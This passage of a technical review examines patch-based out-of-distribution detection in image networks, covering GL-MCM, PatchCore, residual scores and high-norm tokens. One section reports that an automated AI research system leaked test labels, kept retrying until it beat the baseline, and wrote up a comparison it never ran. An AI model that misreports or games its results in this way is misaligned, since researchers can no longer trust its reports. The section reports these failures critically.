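| ResNet-18, women's X-rays | 55.6% | 72.2% |
| VGG-16, pacemakers | 55.8% | 76.4% |
| VGG-16, women's X-rays | 55.2% | 76.3% |

A pacemaker covers a small part of the chest, while sex differences extend over much of it. The last layer detected both almost equally badly, which suggests that relevance to the diagnosis mattered more than size. The best-layer figures are somewhat optimistic because choosing the layer required OOD images.

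Anthony et al. (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, removed real artefacts from images instead of pasting in artificial squares. They took 478 ultrasound and skin images that contained rulers or annotations, outlined each artefact pixel by pixel, and filled the area in from the rest of the same image. The two versions of each image differ only in that area, so any change in the classifier's prediction must come from removing the artefact or from flaws in the filling.

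To measure the loss from pooling itself, an experimenter would also have to vary the size of the artefact and score the same layer before and after pooling. If the artefact could be detected from the patch vectors but not from the pooled vector, pooling would be the cause.

### How much survives in the embedding?

The main reply to these arguments is that an embedding often contains far more information than the class scores use. Garrepalli distinguished what the embedding contains from what the scores use by comparing three AUROC figures for each dataset. The first was for an ordinary score, the highest logit. The second was for an oracle trained to separate known from unknown classes using the same embeddings. The third was for an oracle using embeddings from a network also trained on the unknown classes.

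| Dataset | Highest logit | Oracle, same embedding | Oracle, retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 known classes | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 80 known classes | 71.7% | 78.9% | 80.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the score left about 13 points of available performance unused, and better encoding could add at most 8 more. On CIFAR-100, the gaps were 7 and 2 points. Unlike any real detector, both oracles learned from examples of the classes they had to detect, and the retrained network had also seen the test images.

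Garrepalli also trained a network to reconstruct each image as well as classify it, which forces the embedding to keep more detail. On CIFAR-10, this raised the oracle's AUROC from 90.5% to 98.3%, but almost none of the extra information carried through to the highest logit, whose AUROC rose only from 77.6% to 78.7%.

In *No Free Lunch*, Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) found similar gaps for details of faces. They compared a nearest-neighbour score, which measures the distance to the most similar normal images, with a linear classifier trained on examples of the anomaly. With one pretrained network, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 60.0% for unusual expressions, and the linear classifier had 89.2%. For unusual beard styles, the figures were 60.6% and 94.2%.

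They also tested whether training a network for one task erases information needed for another. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network to recognise people, then used it to look for an unusual expression. The linear classifier reached 84.5%, slightly more than the 82.2% it had reached without fine-tuning, so learning to recognise people hadn't removed the information about expressions. The nearest-neighbour score was only 55.3%. Fine-tuning on expressions instead raised the linear classifier to 97.9% and the nearest-neighbour score to 70.8%. Pretrained networks seem to keep many details that their current task doesn't need, contrary to the assumption of perfect compression.

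A distance score can miss such details because it adds up too many irrelevant features. In the model that Reiss and colleagues analyse, an embedding has $d$ independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal images. An anomaly shifts one of them by $\Delta$. The squared distance from the centre has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$ on normal images, and the anomaly raises its average by $\Delta^2$, so the rise is

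$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2d}}$$

standard deviations. Take a shift of $\Delta = 4$ and a false alarm rate of 5%. The detection rate is 98% with one feature, 79% with ten, 29% with 100 and 13% with 512. The dilution resembles that of averaging over patches, but here it happens across features. It may also help to explain why Dietterich and Guyer measured an AUROC of only 59.7% for the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10, against 88.3% for the highest logit, which weights the features separately for each class.

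*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) concludes that a detector should use the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one. However, nobody knows in advance which attribute will be anomalous. When Li and colleagues used OOD images to choose the most informative directions in the embedding, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

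### Scores that use the residual

Residual-space scores use directions chosen from ID data alone. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which ID embeddings vary most, and these form the principal subspace. The residual is the part of an embedding that lies outside it. The subspace is fitted to ID embeddings, so ID images usually have small residuals. A large residual suggests that the image contains something unusual, even if that feature has no effect on the logits.

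Suppose ID embeddings vary mainly along two axes and hardly at all along a third, and the logits depend only on the first two. A basket at (3, 1, 0.1) and a bucket at (3, 1, 1) then have identical logits, but their residuals are 0.1 and 1. Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines logits and residuals by treating the size of the residual as the logit of an extra class, so a large residual lowers the probabilities of the known classes.

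Such a score can sometimes detect a change that pooling has shrunk. If four of 196 regions change equally and the network averages all regions with equal weight, the embedding moves only about 2% as far as each of those regions did. The score can still detect this shift if ID images vary even less in the same direction. But if surface texture already varies widely among the ID classes, the difference between weave and smooth metal lies inside the principal subspace, and the residual doesn't capture it.

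Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the residual in another way. They apply a random perturbation only to the directions outside the principal subspace and measure how far the embedding moves. After one step, the movement is

$$z_1 - z_0 = U_\perp (A - I)\, U_\perp^\top z_0,$$

where $z_0$ is the centred embedding, the columns of $U_\perp$ span the residual directions, $I$ is the identity matrix and $A$ is a random matrix. The principal part cancels, so the score amounts to a randomly reweighted size of the residual.

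Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of 0% on skin-disease images, but their results are hard to rely on. For a version with no perturbation steps, they report an AUROC of 99.77% and an FPR95 of 42.04%, which can't both be right because an FPR95 of 42% limits AUROC to about 97.9%. They also compared their method with three older scores but not with ViM or the plain residual, so it's unclear whether the perturbation adds anything.

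The evidence on ViM is mixed. Li and colleagues found that it did not consistently beat the maximum softmax probability or the Mahalanobis distance. In a wider comparison of 22 scores, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the benefit of residuals depends on the network. On convolutional networks trained from scratch, the energy score and the highest logit did best on OOD images close to the ID classes, and scores based on distances and class boundaries became more competitive on more distant images. On fine-tuned vision transformers, residual scores and the closely related reconstruction scores were among the best at every distance from the ID classes.

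The paper relates this difference to the geometry of the embeddings. In the convolutional networks, the embeddings of each class cluster tightly around their average, and these averages line up with the classifier's weights. The fine-tuned transformers cluster less tightly and keep more variation from pretraining. Across networks, differences in geometry correlated with differences in the ranking of the scores (coefficients between 0.37 and 0.70).

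Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then used the geometry of one family of convolutional networks to predict which scores would work on another. On average, the gap between the best score on the predicted shortlist and the best available score was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed choice. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, though, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. The feature space therefore helps predict which score will work, at least among similar convolutional networks, but the study doesn't show that it causes the differences.

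If a patch-based method beats the maximum softmax probability on a vision transformer, it may be detecting only what a residual score would detect from the whole-image embedding. A fair test of smaller regions therefore has to include the best whole-image score for the same network.

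## How do patch-based detectors reach a decision about the whole image?

A patch-based detector gives an image 196 scores, one per patch, and must use them to accept or reject the whole image. One rule is to accept the image if any patch looks familiar. Another is to reject it if any patch looks strange, so the two rules can give opposite results for the same image.

### Comparing each patch with the class names

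CLIP's training compared only whole images with text. Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, found a way to compare single patches too, with no further training. In the convolutional version of CLIP, attention pooling takes a weighted sum of the region vectors $\mathbf{v}_i$ and then applies a linear map $P$ into text space. Because $P$ is linear, applying it before the sum gives the same result:

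$$P\Big(\sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i\Big) = \sum_i a_i\, P(\mathbf{v}_i).$$

Each $P(\mathbf{v}_i)$ is a vector in text space that describes one region. Leaving out the sum gives a separate vector for every region, and a detector can compare each one with the word "basket". The equation also shows that the whole image's match with "basket", measured by dot products, is the weighted average of its regions' matches, if we ignore that CLIP splits its attention into several heads.

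The same procedure works with small changes in a vision transformer, where the class token replaces the average as the pooling query and the last layer adds its input back to its output. Taking the last layer's ordinary output at each patch doesn't work, because CLIP's training used only the pooled output. Zhou and colleagues also tried fine-tuning CLIP to label image regions, but the fine-tuned model failed on classes outside the fine-tuning data, probably because fine-tuning broke the link between image and text vectors.

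The patch vectors are usable but rough. *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023) describes the resulting maps as noisy and notes that CLIP wasn't trained to produce good local features. The method is still a common reference point in research on labelling image regions, according to *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026).

### Adding a local score to MCM

Miyai and colleagues apply the MCM formula to every patch and keep the highest value. With $s_{ik}$ as the cosine similarity between patch $i$ and class name $k$, their local score is

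$$S_{\text{L-MCM}}(x) = \max_{i,k} \frac{e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}.$$

The combined score, GL-MCM, adds this to the global one:

$$S_{\text{GL-MCM}}(x) = S_{\text{MCM}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{L-MCM}}(x).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a weight, not a threshold. Miyai and colleagues set it to 0.5 for ImageNet, where one object usually dominates the picture, and to 1 for photographs with more objects.

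At a temperature of 1, as with MCM earlier, each score rises almost linearly with the gap $g$ between the best and the average similarity. GL-MCM therefore ranks images almost exactly by

$$g_{\text{image}} + \lambda\, g_{\text{patch}},$$

where $g_{\text{patch}}$ comes from the best-matching patch. Suppose a stretcher surrounded by people has a gap of 0.06 for the whole image and 0.12 for its best patch. A forest, which is OOD, has gaps of 0.07 and 0.06. MCM ranks the forest as more ID-like. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the totals are 0.12 for the stretcher and 0.10 for the forest, so GL-MCM puts them in the right order.

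### One familiar patch or one strange patch?

L-MCM accepts an image if any region looks familiar. This can be called the best-patch rule, because only the most familiar patch counts. The opposite, the worst-patch rule, rejects an image if any region looks unfamiliar. It uses the highest anomaly score, whose statistics were worked out in an earlier section.

Take a photograph of a basket in a kitchen, with a smooth grey area in the middle of its woven side. Suppose the patches in each region have these familiarity scores:

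| Region | Familiarity |
|---|---|
| Handle | 0.9 |
| Woven side | 0.8 |
| Kitchen wall | 0.4 |
| Smooth grey area | 0.2 |

Each rule needs its own threshold. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images might be 0.7 for the best patch and 0.3 for the worst. The best-patch rule would then accept the photograph because the handle scores 0.9, but the worst-patch rule would reject it because the grey area scores 0.2.

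The right decision depends on what the grey area is. If it is a metal panel that makes the object something other than a basket, the best-patch rule has missed an out-of-distribution object. If it is the sleeve of someone carrying an ordinary basket, the worst-patch rule has raised a false alarm. The four scores are the same in both cases, so no threshold on either rule can separate them. A patch score doesn't show which object the patch belongs to, or whether that part of the object has to look a certain way.

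The best-patch rule can also miss local shifts, because changing any patch except the best one cannot lower the image's score if the other patches' scores stay the same. For example, a bucket with a basket-like handle keeps the handle's high score however smooth its body is. Adding L-MCM to MCM therefore uses local information without testing for local anomalies, and it may even help such a bucket pass as in-distribution.

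A patch whose score is extreme by chance can cause a false alarm under the worst-patch rule and a miss under the best-patch rule. Suppose each patch of a forest photograph has a 1% chance of resembling some known class closely enough to pass. If the patches were independent, the best-patch rule would accept 86% of such photographs, because at least one of their 196 patches would pass.

### PatchCore and its memory of normal patches

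*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, the best-known inspection method that uses the worst-patch rule. The method is based on the premise that one anomalous patch makes the whole image anomalous. It needs only photographs of products without defects.

PatchCore runs each normal photograph through a convolutional network trained on ImageNet and takes features from two middle levels, because the last level has lower resolution and is more specialised for ImageNet's classes. It then averages each position's features with those of its neighbours in a 3 × 3 square and stores the averaged vectors in a memory bank $M$. To keep the bank small, PatchCore repeatedly selects the vector farthest from those already selected, until it has, for example, 1% of the vectors. This covers rare kinds of normal patch better than a random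 sample would.

For a new image, PatchCore finds the distance from each patch vector $\mathbf{p}_i$ to its nearest neighbour in the bank. The image's anomaly score is the largest of these distances, multiplied by a factor $w$:

$$A(x) = w \,\max_i \min_{\mathbf{m} \in M} \lVert \mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{m} \rVert.$$

The factor $w$ raises the score somewhat when the nearest stored patch is unusual. If the calculation uses $b$ neighbours of that patch, $w$ lies between $1 - 1/b$ and 1, so the score still depends mostly on the maximum distance.

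On MVTec AD, the product photographs mentioned earlier, PatchCore reached an AUROC of 99.1% with a quarter of the vectors and 99.0% with only 1%. An ensemble of three networks reached 99.6%. The version with a quarter of the vectors misclassified 42 of 1,725 images at the threshold that gave the best balance of errors on the test set. Roth and colleagues also varied the size of the neighbourhood, and 3 × 3 worked better than the smallest size, even though the task favours small regions, and better than the larger ones.

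PatchCore can use the worst-patch rule because its memory includes normal backgrounds, so a wall is familiar if the training images contain similar walls. A worst-patch rule based on class names would give low scores to ordinary photographs, because a background such as the kitchen wall behind a basket matches none of ImageNet's class names well. Building a memory of normal backgrounds is practical for MVTec AD, where each detector handles one type of product photographed under similar conditions. For ImageNet, the memory would have to cover nearly everything that can appear behind 1,000 kinds of object.

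Gaps in the memory cause false alarms even on factory products. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026) tested this in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, using a simpler version of PatchCore with an average AUROC of 93.4%. Whenever the detector wrongly flagged a normal image, they added that image's unfamiliar patches to the memory. On separate test images, AUROC rose from 82.6% to 92.7% for toothbrushes, which had only 60 training images, and from 90.0% to 98.9% for metal nuts.

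Abbas and colleagues also tried correcting missed defects by deleting the stored patches that resembled them, but this had almost no effect. All of the gain came from showing the detector more normal patches. They used the dataset's correct labels in place of a human reviewer, so a real inspector's mistakes could reduce the benefit.

### What GL-MCM gains, and on which images

Miyai and colleagues tested the three scores on ImageNet and on two collections of everyday scenes, Pascal-VOC and MS-COCO. They selected images from the two scene collections that contained both known and unknown objects, and counted them all as ID. The table gives FPR95 followed by AUROC for CLIP ViT-B/16, averaged over the OOD sets.

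| ID images | MCM | L-MCM | GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 42.74% / 90.77% | 73.59% / 73.73% | 35.25% / 91.51% |
| VOC, one known class per image | 38.88% / 92.86% | 48.72% / 88.08% | 31.12% / 93.81% |
| COCO, one known class per image | 73.96% / 85.55% | 65.30% / 83.74% | 62.21% / 87.94% |
| COCO, several known classes per image | 62.30% / 85.62% | 47.31% / 86.79% | 45.02% / 89.81% |

On ImageNet, the best patch alone is a poor detector. On COCO, it has a lower FPR95 than the whole-image score, and it is better on both metrics when the images contain several known classes. Combining the two scores gives the best average in every row.

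*LoCoOp* (2023) explains that an unknown object in an ID image can lower the global match, and that a good local match can make up for it. Counts from COCO support this. With thresholds that let through about the same number of OOD images, MCM accepted 3,247 of the 5,000 ID images and GL-MCM accepted 3,817. Traffic lights, which tend to be small in photographs, had the largest increase, from 279 to 412.

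These results depend on counting a crowded scene as ID. Someone who wanted to reject every photograph containing an unknown object would count many of the additional acceptances as misses. Miyai and colleagues recognise that users differ on this and let them adjust $\lambda$. But lowering $\lambda$ to zero only brings back MCM, and no positive value makes GL-MCM reject an image because of one strange patch.

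On ImageNet, FPR95 improved by 7.5 points and AUROC by only 0.7. A likely reason is that FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images, which include those where the known object is small or shares the frame with other objects. Raising their scores allows a stricter threshold even if most images keep roughly the same rank. *Local-Prompt* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines GL-MCM with equal weights ($\lambda = 1$) and lists an FPR95 of 35.47% and an AUROC of 90.83% on ImageNet. At that weight, most of the gain in FPR95 over MCM remains, but the gain in AUROC almost disappears.

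Zeng and colleagues also compared the scores on two small groups of similar ImageNet classes, with each group serving once as ID and once as OOD. GL-MCM raised FPR95 from 5.00% to 10.10% with one group as ID and lowered it from 12.51% to 9.00% with the other. It therefore showed no clear benefit for near-OOD images, where attention to detail ought to help most.

The local score combines well with trained prompts. CoOp learns the wording around each class name from a few labelled images. With 16 images per class, switching from MCM to GL-MCM lowered its FPR95 on ImageNet from 36.83% to 30.03%. The same switch lowered FPR95 from 33.98% to 28.68% for LoCoOp, which also trains against background patches. Only the score changed in these comparisons, so the gains come from the local term.

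### Temperature, localisation and network

The temperature strongly affects GL-MCM's performance, as *COOkeD* points out for MCM. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.01, a common setting for classification, cut GL-MCM's AUROC on ImageNet from 91.51% to 84.70% and raised FPR95 from 35.25% to 50.72%.

Competition between similar class names may be part of the reason. Suppose a patch has a similarity of 0.30 to one name and 0.20 to the other 999. At a temperature of 0.01, its score is 0.96. If the similarity to a second name is also 0.30, the score falls to 0.49, although the patch is no less familiar. At a temperature of 1, the second match makes almost no difference. Miyai and colleagues chose the temperature using results on these same benchmarks, so the reported figures may be slightly optimistic.

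Better local vectors make L-MCM, the local score alone, much stronger. Miyai and colleagues replaced CLIP's patch vectors with those of SAN, a network that adapts CLIP to divide images into labelled segments. On ImageNet, L-MCM's AUROC rose from 73.73% to 85.96%, while that of GL-MCM, the combined score, rose only from 91.51% to 92.10%. On VOC, L-MCM reached 96.31%, almost the same as GL-MCM's 96.42%.

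So part of L-MCM's weakness comes from noisy patch vectors rather than local scoring itself. But SAN's vectors describe proposed segments of varying size instead of fixed squares, which means the experiment changed both vector quality and region size and can't show how much each contributed.

The choice of network also changes which images benefit. This table shows FPR95 on ImageNet, with MCM before the arrow and GL-MCM after it.

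| OOD set | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.91% → 17.42% | 31.98% → 32.12% |
| SUN | 37.59% → 30.75% | 46.09% → 36.40% |
| Places | 44.69% → 37.62% | 60.56% → 48.81% |
| Textures | 57.77% → 55.20% | 60.00% → 46.12% |
| Average | 42.74% → 35.25% | 49.66% → 40.86% |

The vision transformer gains most on the plants of iNaturalist, where the convolutional network gains nothing. (Miyai and colleagues' discussion mistakenly reverses the iNaturalist result shown in their tables.) On Textures, the convolutional network gains 14 points. The transformer's FPR95 improves slightly there, but its AUROC falls from 86.11% to 85.54%. With the transformer, L-MCM alone has an AUROC of 59.48% on Textures, not far above chance. A result from one network and one OOD set is therefore weak evidence about local scoring in general.

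### Using more than the best patch

A single patch is unreliable evidence, so several methods combine patches. Miyai and colleagues tried a class-wise average, which assigns each patch to its best-matching class, averages the scores within each class, and keeps the highest average. Added to MCM, this did slightly better than GL-MCM on ImageNet (FPR95 of 33.62% against 35.25%) but clearly worse on VOC (37.94% against 31.12%). A class with only one assigned patch can still have the highest average, so the method doesn't guarantee that the final score reflects more than one patch.

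They also tried keeping the higher of the global and local scores instead of adding them, and FPR95 on ImageNet rose to 51.5%. Taking the higher score has the same weakness as the best-patch rule, since one accidental local match is enough for the image to be accepted. When the scores are added, a weak global match still lowers the image's total score.

Another of their variants is close to a worst-patch rule based on class names, as it penalises an image for its most uncertain patch. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a patch matches all class names about equally. Its AUROC on ImageNet was only 68.76%, but a variant that used the variance of the similarities and kept the most distinctive patch did about as badly, at 68.08%. Entropy and variance measure nearly the same thing at this temperature, so the low scores may be due more to the choice of measure than to the choice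 of patch.

Zeng and colleagues average the $k$ highest local scores. With $k = 1$ this is L-MCM. A larger $k$ requires high scores from more patches, though these needn't be adjacent or match the same class. The method also trains separate prompts for local features, including negative prompts that describe regions unrelated to the known classes. A patch that resembles a negative prompt gets a lower score.

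With four training images per class, the full method reached an FPR95 of 27.66% on ImageNet, compared with 35.47% for untrained GL-MCM. Most of that difference can't be attributed to averaging, because the prompts changed too. When Zeng and colleagues compared the scoring rules on the same trained model, averaging the top $k$ did better than GL-MCM, and including the negative prompts in the score helped further.

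### An entropy-weighted score from an automated researcher

An AI system proposed the most elaborate of these rules. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, built a system that takes a published paper and its code, looks for weaknesses, programs an improvement and writes a new paper. It started from three papers, including the GL-MCM paper.

Entropy-Weighted Local Concept Matching (ELCM) discards the quarter of patches with the highest entropy. It gives extra weight to patches that clearly prefer one class, selects the best 16, and reduces the weight of the more uncertain ones. It then adds up their scores and combines the total with MCM. As the formula is written, the local part is a sum, not an average, so it counts for far more than L-MCM does in GL-MCM. The two methods therefore differ in the balance between global and local evidence as well as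 in how they combine patches.

ELCM lowered the average FPR95 from 35.0% to 29.8% and raised AUROC from 91.3% to 91.9%. On SUN, AUROC fell from 93.1% to 91.5% even though FPR95 improved. Without the global score, AUROC was only 76.56%, so selecting patches more carefully didn't remove the need for whole-image evidence. ELCM is also still essentially a best-patch method. If a smooth metal panel matches no class name, its patches have high entropy, and ELCM tends to discard them even though they are evidence that the object isn't a basket.

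The measured gain is weak evidence. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues note beside the generated paper that the experiment used only a subset of the data, which the paper doesn't mention. Reviews of an earlier version put the test sets at 100 to 500 images. The figures fit that range, but they also suggest that the two methods may have been tested on different numbers of images. ELCM's FPR95 is a whole percentage on every OOD set, as it would be with 100 images per set, while the baseline's figures are all multiples of 0.2%, as they would be with 500.

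If those were the sample sizes, the two methods weren't tested on the same set of images, and the difference of 5.2 points has a standard error of about 2.4 points from the OOD images alone. The system was also designed to keep modifying its code, for up to 50 rounds, until it beat the baseline, so some of the gain may come from selecting a lucky attempt.

The risk report describes more serious failures during development. In the GL-MCM experiments, the system often normalised scores within each batch of test images. Each batch contained only ID images or only OOD images, so the normalisation leaked information about the correct answer and produced false gains. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues found no such leak in the final papers, but they found that the ELCM paper discusses a comparison of alternative scoring formulas that the system never ran. The paper also reports that removing a "spatial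 correlation" step left the results unchanged, although the code had never used that step.

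## Why are patch scores unstable?

A patch on a basket's handle can get a different score even though the object is still a basket. The grid may cut the handle in a different place, the basket may be in another room, or the network may have changed what it stores at that position. Some of these problems require larger regions, while others require a different network or different training.

### A patch often shows too little

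A 16-pixel square covers about 0.5% of a 224-pixel image. A smooth grey patch of this size could come from a bucket, a refrigerator or the wall behind a basket. Suppose such a patch appears in 80% of bucket photographs and 20% of basket photographs. A detector that rejects every image with this patch catches 80% of the buckets, but its false alarm rate is 20%, four times the usual limit of 5%. If it rejects only images with a smooth grey area directly below a basket-like handle, it might catch 60% of the buckets and reject 1% of the baskets.

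A better network can't solve this problem, because the square looks the same in both kinds of photograph. Adding more normal patches to PatchCore's memory bank lowers the anomaly scores of grey walls, but it also lowers the scores of the sides of buckets.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) give an idea of how little one patch can reveal. They trained a linear classifier to recognise bird species from a single, randomly chosen patch vector from DINOv2, a network that learns from images without labels. The classifier was right 18.6% of the time with ordinary patches and 91.3% with the class token. On ImageNet, where the classes differ more, the figures were 65.8% and 86.0%. Many random patches show only background, so a patch on the wing would probably do better than these averages.

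To test this cause, an experimenter could crop the same spot at several sizes and run each crop through the network separately, so that no information comes from outside the crop. If false alarms fall as the crop grows, the small patches contained too little information. PatchCore performed better with 3 × 3 neighbourhoods than with the smallest size, which fits this explanation.

### Patch vectors also describe their surroundings

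Leaving out normalisation and the use of several attention heads, each self-attention layer of a vision transformer updates the vector $\mathbf{h}_i$ at position $i$ to

$$\mathbf{h}_i' = \mathbf{h}_i + \sum_j A_{ij}\, W\mathbf{h}_j, \qquad \sum_j A_{ij} = 1,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ and $W$ is a learned matrix. After 12 such layers, the vector at the handle's position describes a handle in its setting.

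*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information about the whole image ordinary patch vectors contain. A linear classifier given one random patch vector identified the image's ImageNet class 59% of the time with OpenCLIP-B, an open reproduction of CLIP, and 50% to 74% of the time across six networks. Such high accuracy suggests that the vectors carry information from elsewhere in the image, although some backgrounds also reveal the class.

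A classifier trained to predict each patch's position from its vector was right only 7% of the time with OpenCLIP-B, choosing among 196 positions. With the largest DINOv2, it was right 45% of the time, choosing among 1,369. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute DINOv2's advantage to its training, which includes predicting the content of hidden patches. Other networks' patch scores may therefore not be as unstable as CLIP's.

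Mixing information between patches can help detection as well as harm it. The smooth body of a bucket may change the vectors on its basket-like handle enough to lower their match with "basket", so the body affects even the best-patch score. But a person standing beside an ordinary basket can also change the vectors on its handle, and may lower their match too.

Mixing is also one reason why patch errors are partly shared. Suppose patch errors start out independent, and mixing then makes each patch's error 70% its own and 30% a mixture of other patches' errors. If the mixture is the average over all 196 patches, the individual errors in it nearly cancel, and the correlation between two patches is only about 0.5%. If every patch takes its 30% from the same single patch, the correlation is about 16%. Patches therefore share more error when attention concentrates on a few positions.

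A direct test would replace a basket's body with a bucket's, leave the handle's pixels untouched, and measure how much the handle's vectors change. *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026) proposes a remedy that sets many attention weights to exactly zero but still lets any two patches interact. The remedy isn't designed to suppress the background, because background often contains useful context.

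### Some background patches store information about the whole image

Large vision transformers use a few patch positions for a different purpose. In DINOv2, Darcet and colleagues found that most patch vectors had a norm (length) below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. On a 14 × 14 grid, that would be four or five patches, about as many as the small anomaly covered in the earlier example.

These high-norm vectors tend to appear where a patch looks like its neighbours, as in a plain background. Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single vectors from DINOv2 to find out what the high-norm ones contain. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

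| What the classifier predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Bird species | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Aircraft model | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |

A high-norm vector holds less information about its own location and often far more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues propose that the network learns which patches are redundant and reuses their vectors to store information about the whole image.

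A patch vector that summarises the whole photograph could mislead a patch-based detector in several ways. A patch of bare wall might match "basket" because there is a basket elsewhere in the photograph, in which case the patch score repeats the whole-image score. A distance-based score might treat the unusual vector as an anomaly. These vectors also appear in uniform areas like the smooth side of a bucket, so the network may overwrite the detail that distinguishes the bucket from a basket.

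Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) showed in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* that high-norm vectors can hide local detail. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, these vectors first appear in the sixth layer, and fewer than ten neurons seem to produce them. The researchers could move the vectors to any position by changing where those neurons were active. When they moved them onto text added to a picture to fool the network, its robustness to this attack improved by 43%.

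The usual remedy is to add registers, extra learned vectors that belong to no patch and the network discards at the end. Darcet and colleagues trained three kinds of network with registers, and the high-norm patches disappeared from all three. On a test of finding objects without labels, DINOv2's score rose from 35.3 to 55.4, but OpenCLIP's fell from 38.8 to 37.1. Removing the high-norm patches may therefore do little for OOD detectors that use CLIP.

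Jiang and colleagues achieved a similar effect without retraining by adding one extra vector and moving the high-norm activity into it. Switching that activity off instead lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the network needs to store the information somewhere.

The problem persists in some current networks. *DINOv3* (2025) uses four registers and has no clear high-norm patches. Baxevanakis and colleagues found such patches in small networks too, including OpenCLIP-B, but not in the original DINO or the base-sized DINOv2. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a more severe version of the problem in SigLIP2, a newer image–text network whose public versions lack trained registers, and *SinkPruner* (2026) still finds high-norm patches in CLIP-based networks.

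A simple test for OOD detection would be to compute the patch scores before and after using Jiang and colleagues' method to move the high-norm activity out of the image. Their own experiments measured other abilities, such as classification, segmentation and depth estimation.

### CLIP learned to match captions with whole images

Training on whole images doesn't determine how well each patch matches a caption. Suppose the pooling weight is split equally between a basket and a wall, and the whole image's match with "basket" is 0.25, the average of the two regions' matches. The basket's patches could match at 0.30 and the wall's at 0.20, or the other way round. The caption fits the whole image equally well in both cases, so the network can't learn from this image alone which region is the basket.

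Other images help the network learn which patches match the caption, because walls appear with many different captions while woven patches appear mostly with a few. This may be why CLIP's patch vectors are usable at all. But this training signal is indirect, and the network can also match the caption by using attention to spread information about the basket to patches of wall.

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) found signs of such spreading by comparing each patch's vector with the class token. Under several kinds of training, background patches were more similar to the class token than would be expected if they described only the background. The paper attributes this to the combination of whole-image training and unrestricted attention, and finds that limiting long-range attention reduces the problem. These results are only indirect evidence about patch–text matching,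 because the paper compares patches with the class token rather than with text. The improvement in L-MCM when SAN's vectors replaced CLIP's is also consistent with spreading, although that experiment changed the regions as well as the vectors.

An experimenter could separate the two problems by scoring the same patch vectors against class names and then against stored patches from ID images. If only the scores against class names are unstable, the likely cause is the weak link between the vectors and text. If both sets of scores are unstable, the problem is probably in the vectors themselves.

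### Backgrounds that predict the class

Even if a patch vector described its own square perfectly, the square might show a spurious feature that misleads the detector. A spurious feature, such as water behind a duck, accompanies a class in the training data without defining it. A classifier that uses water to recognise ducks can then treat a boat on a lake as familiar.

Ming, Yin and Li (2022), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe an image as

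$$x = \tau(z_{\text{inv}}, z_e),$$

where $z_{\text{inv}}$ stands for the invariant features that define the class, such as a bird's beak and claws, $z_e$ stands for the environmental features, such as the scenery, and $\tau$ combines them into an image. They distinguish two types of OOD image. A spurious OOD image has a new object but a familiar environment, like the boat on the lake. A non-spurious OOD image is new in both respects, like a cat indoors when the classifier knows only waterbirds and landbirds.

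Their main experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They varied the share $r$ of training images in which the background matched the type of bird. At $r = 0.5$ the background doesn't help predict the type of bird, and at $r = 0.9$ it matches the type in 90% of training images. The spurious OOD images were land and water scenes from Places. The table gives FPR95 followed by AUROC for the energy score on a convolutional network.

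| OOD images | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.7$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water scenes (spurious) | 59.9% / 88.5% | 74.2% / 81.0% | 74.4% / 79.8% |
| iSUN scenes | 19.7% / 91.9% | 43.2% / 91.8% | 57.4% / 82.5% |
| LSUN scenes | 22.6% / 90.8% | 43.3% / 90.1% | 52.7% / 84.6% |
| House numbers | 15.3% / 95.7% | 25.5% / 95.6% | 43.9% / 93.3% |

Detection got worse as the correlation rose, even for OOD images with unrelated backgrounds. FPR95 rose by nearly 38 points for iSUN. The increase for the spurious images is less clear, because their FPR95 varied by about 12 points between the four training runs. The correlation can't be the only reason for the misses, since the spurious images were already hard to detect at $r = 0.5$ and a lake without a bird resembles much of a waterbird photograph whatever the classifier has learned.

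The classifier did use the background, since it labelled 93.9% of the OOD images with water as waterbirds and 80.7% of those with land as landbirds. A spurious feature can also be a trait of the person pictured, such as gender. In a second experiment, which used celebrity portraits, most of the grey-haired people were men, and a classifier of hair colour labelled 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired.

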